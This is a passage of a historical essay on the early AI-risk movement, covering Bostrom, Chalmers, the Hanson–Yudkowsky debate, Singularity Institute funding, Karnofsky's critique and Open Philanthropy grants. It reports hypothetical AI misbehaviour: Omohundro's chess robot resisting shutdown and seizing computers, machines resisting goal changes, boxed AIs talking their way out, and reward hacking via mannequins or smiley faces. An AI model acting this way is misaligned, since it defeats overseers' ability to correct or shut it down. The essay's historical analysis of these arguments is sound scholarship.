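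For software, Bostrom favoured artificial neural networks that learn from experience over systems that people fill with facts by hand. This choice proved sound, although he doubted that backpropagation, the method that now trains nearly all such networks, would work on large ones. He expected machines that reached human level to help build better ones, so that superintelligence would soon follow. He said little about danger. He wrote that it was "a contentious topic" whether anyone could guarantee that such machines would be harmless, and he expected people to build them either way.

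The hardware forecast held up for the first few years. In an October 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's figure, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to give the case for early superintelligence, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

### A more respectable transhumanism

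In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom later wrote, in a 2005 history of transhumanism, that they wanted a more mature and academically respectable version of the movement, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, described the association as less libertarian than the extropians and "more academically spirited". (He dated it to 1997, and Bostrom's arrival on the extropian list to 1996, each a year away from the usual date.)

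The association drew up statements of transhumanist values and started a peer-reviewed journal, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which later became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. The association was slow to gain respectability. In October 2005, *The Philosophy of the Future*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, remarked that the association "may soon even have its own professionally designed logo".

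### "Existential Risks"

*Existential risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the most influential of the early papers, introduced the field's central concept. It came out in that journal in March 2002, when Bostrom was teaching at Yale. The journal was peer-reviewed, but his own association had started it.

He sorted risks into six categories by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are the global and terminal ones, where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

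The second half of that definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, three of which can leave survivors. He defined three of the classes in terms of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of beings whom technology has made far more intelligent and long-lived than people today.

| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
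| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, through accident or malice. | People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. |
| Crunch | Humanity survives in some form but can never reach posthumanity. | Civilisation collapses after using up the easily mined coal, oil and minerals, and the survivors cannot rebuild it. |
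| Shriek | Humanity reaches posthumanity, but only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. | A mind copied into a computer keeps improving itself, takes over, and stops anyone else from following. |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses what people value. | Beings that spend nothing on unproductive pleasures outcompete those that do, until no one is left who enjoys anything. |

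AI was not yet the chief worry. Bostrom roughly ranked the bangs by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks.

He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. He called this a subjective opinion and did not calculate it from the separate risks. In 1997 he was no longer sure that the doomsday argument was flawed, but by 2002 he thought it would be a mistake to apply it to humanity's actual situation, so his 25 percent figure did not depend on it.

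Three of his recommendations lasted. "Maxipok" is the rule of thumb that people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. "Differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, since bans are hard to enforce. He also argued that states should be ready, in an extreme case, to use force against a country that refused to control a technology capable of destroying everyone. People can use any of these recommendations to justify drastic measures even when their estimate of the danger is wrong.

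In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk needlessly high, which demotes planetary-scale violence to a lesser category. Bostrom had anticipated part of this objection, writing that a conventional world war would be extremely horrible and that calling a risk endurable did not make it acceptable. But under maxipok, preventing such harms does come second to preventing existential catastrophe.

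The definition also contained a transhumanist judgement. Bostrom would have counted it as an existential disaster if humanity lived on comfortably for a million years but never became posthuman. His 2013 wording refers instead to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", which people with no interest in posthumanity can accept. *Extinction of the human species*, a recent scholarly review, uses the 2013 version.

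The paper had ties to the groups in the previous section. Bostrom gave an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and suggested in a notice on Foresight's website that it might become one of the institute's white papers. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for their help, along with Leslie and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis of how a superintelligence could end up with the wrong goals.

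### Paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) focused on AI. Bostrom, who was by then at Oxford, published this short paper in the second volume of a systems-research institute's collection on decision-making.

Its best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth, and then growing regions of space, into paperclip factories, and would resist any attempt to change its goal. In the 1998 symposium, Bostrom had made a similar point with park benches, but could not see why anyone would build such a machine. He now took seriously the possibility that well-meaning programmers might build one by mistake.

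The machine would resist any change to its goal because it would judge the change by the goal it already had. Yudkowsky had relied on the same principle in *Creating Friendly AI*. Bostrom drew the hopeful conclusion that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. He said that the argument need not apply to people, whose competing drives often leave them without a single top goal. It applies to a machine with a clearly stated top goal, and he advised giving the machine one. The same stability would make a mistake in the original goal very hard to correct.

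Bostrom relied on Yudkowsky in citing the AI-box experiments as preliminary evidence that a confined superintelligence could talk its way out, and in adopting "friendliness" as the right top goal. He may have been ahead of Yudkowsky in suggesting that the machine be asked how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better minds. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" made a similar proposal a year later.

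He ended by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". So in 2003 the leading academic writer on AI risk still wanted to speed AI up. He gave the same reason as *The Plan to Singularity*, that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology if it came first. He added that if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both.

### Oxford, and a book with Yudkowsky in it

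Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology millionaire and futurist who had also endowed the Oxford school to which FHI belonged. Bloom, Pace and colleagues note in *Existential risk* that the institute's purpose was partly to study existential risks. Its fellows also worked on human enhancement and the ethics of new technology. FHI allowed people to work on these questions full time with an Oxford affiliation, without first having to persuade philosophy journals that the questions were worth studying.

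FHI never fully fit into its philosophy faculty. According to the institute, the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed in April 2024.

Established scientists were more willing to discuss extinction than the Singularity. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. But Burden et al. report that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He also compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

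In *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 handbook chapter, Bostrom listed Rees's estimate, Leslie's (which he gave as 30 percent over five centuries) and his own. He found the agreement unsettling, but warned that people who think the threats severe are more likely to write books about them. The estimates also measure different things. Rees was writing about the survival of civilisation, which could collapse without humans going extinct. Bostrom now gave his 25 percent a deadline of 2100, which his 2002 paper had not stated.

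*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) brought these people together. Bostrom edited it with Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astrophysicist, and Rees wrote the foreword. The contributors included the physicist Frank Wilczek, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, and specialists on volcanoes, epidemics and nuclear terrorism. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, wrote two chapters. One was about biases that distort judgement of such risks. In the other he warned against imagining an AI as a kind of person, and argued that its makers would have to solve the problem of its goals before it became powerful.

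The book gave Yudkowsky a publication that academics could cite, though the volcano specialists who also appeared in it were not endorsing his view of AI. In 2003 Bostrom had to refer readers to Yudkowsky's web pages, but in the 2009 chapter he could support his statement about superintelligent machines by citing an Oxford University Press book.

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Price has said that it began when he and Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. The centre also studies biological and environmental dangers, so Rees could join it without accepting Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecasts.

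Work on AI risk remained harder to publish in journals than in edited books. Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote that the topic had until then been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. One major exception had come from a philosopher outside the circle.

### Chalmers and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*

David Chalmers was famous for his work on consciousness when the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, invited him to speak. He turned the talk into a long article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", which the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published in 2010. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, later called it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal.

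Chalmers used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers cautiously allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Every premise also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, loss of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way, so the conclusion is compatible with people deciding to stop.

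He gave two main reasons for premise 1. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate designers should be able to do it too. The journal published 26 responses in 2012, and in one of them Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion, so its evolution here may be weak evidence about how hard it is to produce. The doomsday argument relies on similar reasoning. They concluded that the argument from evolution could survive this objection at least in part, depending on disputed questions about how observers should reason.

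Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method that they can improve, such as programming or machine learning, then improving it should yield AI+. Chalmers acknowledged that some methods can't be improved in this way. Having children, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but doing it more carefully does not produce superhuman intelligence. Copying a brain might have the same limitation.

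Premise 3 needs more support than the others. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so that each generation can improve on itself by at least as much as the last one did. Diminishing returns would undermine this assumption. Suppose the first gain is 10 points on some scale of intelligence and every later gain is half the one before. Each machine builds a better one, but the total improvement never reaches 20 points, and the process never produces AI++.

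Chalmers raised this objection himself and replied that a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities would be more likely to produce breakthroughs, and so a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. He argued that even among people, modest differences in ability have large effects on what they design, as when Alan Turing helped invent the computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

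The comparison with Turing supports the claim that ability matters a great deal, but premise 3 also requires machines to get better at solving the problems at least as fast as the problems get harder. Turing worked when the field was new and one person could still make some of its largest discoveries. Chalmers could not settle by philosophical argument whether the later steps would be as easy, because that depends on how hard AI research is.

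## How did blogs, effective altruism and donors enlarge the community?

Many of the people who joined the AI-risk community between 2006 and 2012 came through blogs that were mostly about other subjects. Edited books and journal articles made AI risk easier to cite, but they brought in few people.

### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about how people go wrong in their beliefs and how they might do better. He and Yudkowsky wrote most of it. Yudkowsky posted almost daily for long stretches until the spring of 2009, writing about probability, evolution, the meaning of words, quantum physics and ethics. Readers call these essays the Sequences because he arranged them in series that build on one another.

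Yudkowsky taught reasoning because he thought the builders of a superhuman machine might get only one attempt. He also needed recruits, and the book on rationality that he mentioned to the SL4 list in 2003 was meant to attract programmers good enough to work on the problem. His blog attracted them before the book existed. Someone could read hundreds of posts about bias and probability before forming a view on AI, and by then would know Yudkowsky's vocabulary and probably trust his judgement.

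In 2009 he moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write posts and vote on other people's. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the launch to February, and the Effective Altruism Forum's short history of the site dates it to early March. Scott Alexander, later a well-known blogger, soon became a regular contributor. His surveys of the readership drew 166 responses in 2009 and 1,090 in 2011. Responding was voluntary, so these figures reflect the keener readers rather than the whole audience.

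The evidence on how people joined the community is patchier. According to the MIRI timeline, many of the institute's visiting fellows first found it through LessWrong. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky serialised between 2010 and 2015. Four donors are a tiny sample, but four major donors can be enough to fund a small charity.

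LessWrong declined after about 2013, when Yudkowsky was concentrating on fiction and Alexander had started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak, and it recovered only after the site relaunched in late 2017. Part of the community had moved elsewhere, so the site's traffic in those years is a poor measure of the community's size.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

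In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two main writers on the blog Overcoming Bias, argued there about how sudden an intelligence explosion would be and whether one project could pull far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours. He argued that people have improved their tools, farms and institutions but have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI could rewrite its own code, and each gain would make it better at finding the next. He expected this process either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because steady growth would require the returns on each improvement to fall within a narrow range. His main historical evidence was human evolution. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and fairly modest changes to the brain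 since then have given humans far more power.

The outcome depends heavily on how strongly each gain in ability speeds up further gains. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to its ability, its ability doubles at regular intervals. If the rate is proportional to the square of its ability, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the formula passes every finite level within two years. No physical machine could follow the formula all the way, but a small change in the assumed returns can turn regular doubling into explosive growth.

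Hanson agreed that machines might make the economy grow extraordinarily fast. By his estimates, the world economy doubled roughly every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, and another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months. But he expected many people and firms to share the growth. No single village took over the world by inventing farming, because its neighbours could trade with it and copy it. He thought ability consists mostly of many small pieces of know-how, which one team could not accumulate faster than the rest of the world combined. He also distrusted forecasts that relied on new abstractions, such as recursive self-improvement, that nobody had tested against past cases.

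Both men were generalising from very few examples. Hanson had a handful of economic transitions, none of which involved machines designing machines. One objection to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is that humans owe much of their power to language and accumulated culture, which would support Hanson's view. The disagreement mattered to donors. If one machine could overtake everyone within weeks, its goals would decide the future, and it made sense to pay a small group to work out those goals in advance. If many systems improved together, people would have more chances to correct mistakes, and a theory devised in 2008 would probably matter less.

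### Summits, fellows and Peter Thiel

The Singularity Institute also recruited in person. It held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and ran one every year until 2012. From 2009 the event alternated between New York and San Francisco. The speakers included scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists, many of whom did not share the institute's views. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit, and DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor in their company, through the 2010 Summit.

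The Summits roughly covered their costs. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) released, Jaan Tallinn valued them as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. But speaking at one did not mean endorsing the institute. Karnofsky (2011) told the institute's staff in an interview that many impressive people had loose connections with it but few explicitly supported its mission.

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had become the institute's most important donor. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, and he joined its board of advisers that February. Staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the institute had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which Thiel gave $250,000. Its chief operating officer added that receipts for 2010 would exceed the $631,794 of 2009, so Thiel's share was probably a little under 40 percent. Other wealthy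 supporters also matched donations, including Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who did so up to $125,000 over the winter of 2010–11.

The institute spent about $500,000 a year, including Yudkowsky's salary of $80,000 and about $15,000 a month for a visiting fellows programme. The programme began in 2009 and brought people to live and work with the staff for weeks or months. Most fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The fellows worked on decision theory, formal models of friendliness, and why we see no signs of alien life. Staff said the programme had brought in almost enough donations to cover its cost, which suggests it was as useful for fundraising as for research.

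### The link with effective altruism

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they think most effective, and at first most of them focused on global poverty. But anyone who wants to do the most good has to ask whether future people count. Bostrom had argued in a 2003 essay, "Astronomical Waste", that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk before almost everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Ord had ties to Bostrom's institute, and Nick Beckstead, who helped start Giving What We Can's first American chapter, later worked there.

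People on LessWrong also took an interest in effective charity. In 2010 the site published an article urging readers to give generously and effectively, and held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, became full-time organisations in 2012. The name "effective altruism" came into wide use the following year.

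The most important meeting was with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. That year Karnofsky met Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, and Carl Shulman, who told him about AI risk. Karnofsky liked their explicit reasoning but doubted their conclusions. He tried arguments like Bostrom's on his friends, who tended to find that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He wrote on the GiveWell blog (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for donors.

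Some of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation. By that reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10²⁰ future lives is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. Yudkowsky had named this kind of argument "Pascal's Mugging", after an imaginary mugger who threatens to use magic powers to kill a vast number of people unless the victim hands over money. Karnofsky rejected the argument, and so did the institute, which claimed that its chances of success were much better than minute.

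### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He had three main objections to its case.

Karnofsky thought that an AI with supposedly friendly goals would still be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built a superhuman machine and written a proof that its goals were good, and that a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof. He estimated that switching the machine on would still carry a more than 90 percent chance of catastrophe. The proof might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might omit something, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. He believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

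Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". A tool works like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. An "agent" would carry out the best action itself. He thought even a very intelligent program could stop at displaying its results, and that such a tool might help people solve the problem of friendliness. He argued that by assuming advanced AI would be an agent, the institute was promoting the more dangerous approach. Billy Brown had proposed building a tool instead of a mind on the extropian list in 1998, but the institute had published no clear answer to the idea.

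The institute's scenario depended on several specific events, including a sudden jump to general AI. Karnofsky instead expected specialised programs to improve gradually and change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. Hanson's arguments in the 2008 debate supported a similar conclusion.

The rest of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought it had achieved too little to justify its belief in its own superior rationality. He had enjoyed most of the Sequences, but compared them to good essays on what makes a basketball player great, which do not show that the writer can play. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, equal to 22 percent of that year's budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating, partly because it would give the staff a reason to improve.

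Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, had read a draft and largely accepted the criticism, saying that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never answered in clear writing. Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that June. He argued that a route planner is safe because people know what they want from a route and can see whether they are getting it. A superhuman planner's proposals would have more consequences than anyone could read through, so someone would have to specify which consequences it should report. He thought this would require much of the same theory as building a friendly agent.

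In his reply, he identified a real weakness in the proposal, since a person who cannot understand a plan is a weak safeguard. He did not answer the worry about untested theories, which applied at least as much to his own approach.

The institute began a monthly newsletter in August 2012 and held the first of a series of technical workshops in November. In December Singularity University announced that it was buying the Summit, and the institute took the name MIRI in January 2013. A separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the teaching of reasoning. Muehlhauser had already been planning reforms, so it is hard to tell how many of these changes were due to Karnofsky.

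### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2015 Karnofsky thought AI risk was a real problem, and in 2016 he called it an outstanding cause for philanthropy. He described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* and summarised it in a September 2016 blog post, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

Karnofsky had assumed that important questions have experts, and that AI experts ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, perhaps involving tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Most seemed uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, and they had no detailed reply. He expected them to ignore or ridicule Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it appeared in 2014, but it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that machines' goals were a problem. Hardly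 anyone used his own argument about tools. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced Karnofsky that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. He thought this method might make agents easier to build than tools. Modern networks were also much harder to inspect than the transparent software he had pictured in 2012.

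In 2012 Karnofsky took other people's silence as a sign that they had unstated objections. He later took it as a sign that few experts had thought about the question, which fitted what he heard from researchers. But a lack of good rebuttals is only modest evidence that a danger is real. He had also found the book's message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years, though clearer and more careful. The book, written by an Oxford professor, therefore brought attention to arguments that had been largely ignored when they appeared on a blog.

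Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had changed too. By then, Beckstead was both his colleague and his housemate. Karnofsky considered this change a relatively minor influence, though no one else can measure it.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell Labs, which GiveWell announced in 2011 to examine causes outside its usual range. Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Karnofsky said at a June 2017 event that donors gave more than $100 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2016, across all its causes (transcribed in Open Philanthropy, 2017). No earlier supporter of work on AI risk had that much money.

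Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was small by comparison, at $500,000, or about a quarter of MIRI's projected spending for 2016. Before deciding, Open Philanthropy had its technical advisers and eight outside academics assess five pieces of MIRI's recent mathematical work. The advisers thought a bright graduate student working alone could have produced about as much in one to three years, and most doubted that the research was crucial to making AI safe. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put off some mainstream AI researchers. It still made the grant, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem so early and partly because the reviewers might be wrong. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far, soon after a private donor, Blake Borgeson, had given $300,000.

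A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that the main reason was a respected machine-learning researcher's very favourable review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now thought the work more likely to prove extremely valuable.

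Universities and OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, received larger sums. Open Philanthropy (2016) helped Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, hoping an academic centre would establish AI safety as a field. In the table, the figures for FHI come from *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), and MIRI's last figure comes from *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

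| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | one year |
| 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | not given here |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | three years |
| 2018 | FHI (including work on risks other than AI) | $12,250,810 | three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | two years |

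These seven awards, an incomplete list, total about $56.7 million. More than half went to OpenAI, which was mainly trying to make AI more capable. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it was paying mainly for a partnership. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. The grant also supported an organisation building the technology that worried the donors, which is an obvious objection to it.

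### What the money bought, and the dependence it created

For most of its history, the community could not have survived on ordinary research funding. MIRI's work did not fit into an academic discipline, had no product to sell, and might not prove useful for decades. A few donors who accepted the argument could pay people to work on it full time without waiting for academic opinion to change. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on these donors and the groups they fund, links the niche movement's later entry into the mainstream to its involvement with leading AI laboratories and policy discussions.

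The same arrangement left organisations dependent on the judgement of very few people. Thiel supplied more than a third of the Singularity Institute's income in 2010. *Timeline of AI safety* suggests that he stopped giving in this area after 2015, just before Open Philanthropy became a major donor. By late 2017, Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. When it explained its grant to OpenAI, it said that it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at its other AI grantees than at OpenAI.

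A dominant donor's decisions also affect an organisation's reputation. Open Philanthropy kept MIRI's 2016 grant small partly because a larger one might have looked like a strong endorsement, and it worried less about this after it funded other groups. Researchers seeking a job or a grant had good reason to care which problems Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers found promising. This need not have made anyone insincere, but it makes agreement among the funded groups weaker evidence than agreement among groups with separate funders.

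People at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI also had close personal ties. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI when it received the $30 million. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties on the grant's web page. Outsiders could therefore take them into account, but the field still lacked the independent review that a larger one with more funders would have had.

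## How did AI researchers respond before 2014?

Before 2014, very few AI researchers wrote down answers to the Singularity Institute, though Karnofsky had assumed they had good ones. The researchers who discussed AI's dangers at length mostly belonged to a small group that hoped to build general intelligence themselves.

### The AGI community

In the early 2000s most AI researchers worked on single problems, such as recognising speech or scheduling deliveries. Goertzel wanted a machine that could learn to do almost anything a person can. When Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about such machines, Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who had worked for his company, suggested "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The book included a long chapter by Yudkowsky on how a general intelligence might be organised.

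The AGI researchers had their own mailing list, and the same people argued there and on SL4. Not all of them shared Yudkowsky's fears. Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI* and later served as the Singularity Institute's director of research. But in October 2010 he published a blog post about what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that almost any AGI built without a proof of its friendliness would end the human race. He said he had never seen a clear argument for it. He thought people would learn to make AGI safe by building early versions and experimenting with them.

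### Hibbard against Yudkowsky

Bill Hibbard, who wrote software for visualising weather data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the most sustained criticism from inside this circle. In 2001 he had proposed building superintelligent machines by reinforcement learning and rewarding them for human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. On 9 May 2003 he sent both lists *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which attacked the institute's design (Hibbard, 2003).

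His first objection was political. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by rich organisations. Companies would design these AIs to pursue profit and governments would design them to pursue power, whatever the researchers wanted. He thought only a public movement and an agency with the power to inspect and regulate could prevent this. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an organisation could claim to follow them while serving itself.

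Yudkowsky answered within hours. He thought the danger was that people would destroy the world by accident because they did not understand what they were building. He argued that anyone who knew how to give a machine chosen values could also give it fair ones, and would see no reason to fight over it. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the problem well enough to write them themselves. He admitted that his own theory was unfinished.

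He also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. One was that AI would improve gradually, in many places at once, without any "first" AI pulling ahead. Another was that a government inspector could tell from a design whether it was safe. Goertzel suggested that the main dispute was over how fast the change would happen. If it took decades, there would be time to pass laws. Five years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the same question.

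At the end of May, Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's own design. He argued that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could get its reward from "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would behave well until it was strong enough to replace people with them. Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would form a model of the world that links happiness to family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He pointed out that a baby loves its mother at first for warmth and milk, and later for much more.

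Yudkowsky used a similar example in his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard called this contradictory in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), because the machine was supposed to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

The contradiction disappears if the part of the machine that predicts the world is separate from the part that rewards it. Suppose the second part is a fixed recogniser that awards points for smiles. The first part can distinguish mannequins from people, but if the recogniser awards points for mannequins anyway, a machine that acts to collect points will make mannequins. Hibbard was right that engineers could build a far better recogniser than the crude one in the example. But a powerful machine would search for whatever scored highest, including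 objects unlike anything its builders had tested, so the recogniser would need to be right about those too. The baby's love grows because human brains develop that way, and a machine with a fixed reward might not develop the same way.

Hibbard's political argument was stronger. Rich companies did go on to build the most powerful systems, and in his reply Yudkowsky offered no way to restrain them beyond hoping that people who understood the problem would behave well.

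By 2006 Hibbard had replaced his first proposal with one that started from people's expressed agreement. His list of work, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a 2012 paper in which he proposed preventing wireheading by defining a machine's goals in terms of its model of the world. That September he posted "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", a note about the column in which he had made his first proposal. Another of his papers won the institute's prize for the best AGI safety paper at the 2012 AGI conference, and in December he became one of the institute's research associates.

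### Omohundro's chess robot

The first AGI conference took place at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008 and included a workshop on the social and ethical consequences of AGI. Hibbard gave a talk there on the politics of AI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist trained in physics, had ten minutes to summarise *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which became the conference's best-known paper on AI risk.

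An earlier speaker, who worked on the ethics of military robots, had joked that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be dangerous, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, regardless of what the goal is or how the system was built. He argued that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind would share certain "drives", which are tendencies that follow from having a goal and don't require feelings.

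In a hypothetical example, a robot's only goal is to play as many games of chess as possible. It plays 20 games a day and could run for another 1,000 days, but a technician comes to switch it off.

- If the robot lets the technician do it, it plays no more games. If it resists and has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, it can expect 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000 games, so it resists.
- If it takes over a second computer and doubles its speed, it can expect 40,000 games instead of 20,000. It has a reason to take the computer even if somebody else needs it.
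- If the technician offers to make it a draughts player instead, it refuses, as Bostrom's paperclip maker would, because a draughts player plays no chess.

A robot designed to prove theorems or collect stamps would have the same reasons as a chess-playing robot to stay switched on, gather resources and protect its goal. Bostrom later developed this idea under the name "instrumental convergence".

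Omohundro did not think that barriers to self-modification would help much. If programmers gave a machine a revulsion at changing its own code, for example, it might build a second machine to make the changes. But he allowed that a machine might sometimes have reason to change its goals. Carl Shulman had pointed out to him that it might add a desire for revenge, and show its opponents that it had done so, to deter attacks.

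The main objection is that nobody has to build a machine like the one in the example. An ordinary chess program only compares board positions, which don't include its off switch. Even a program that knew about the switch would gain nothing by resisting if its goal were to choose one good move. Omohundro's conclusion applies only to a machine that understands the world beyond the game and pursues an open-ended goal in it.

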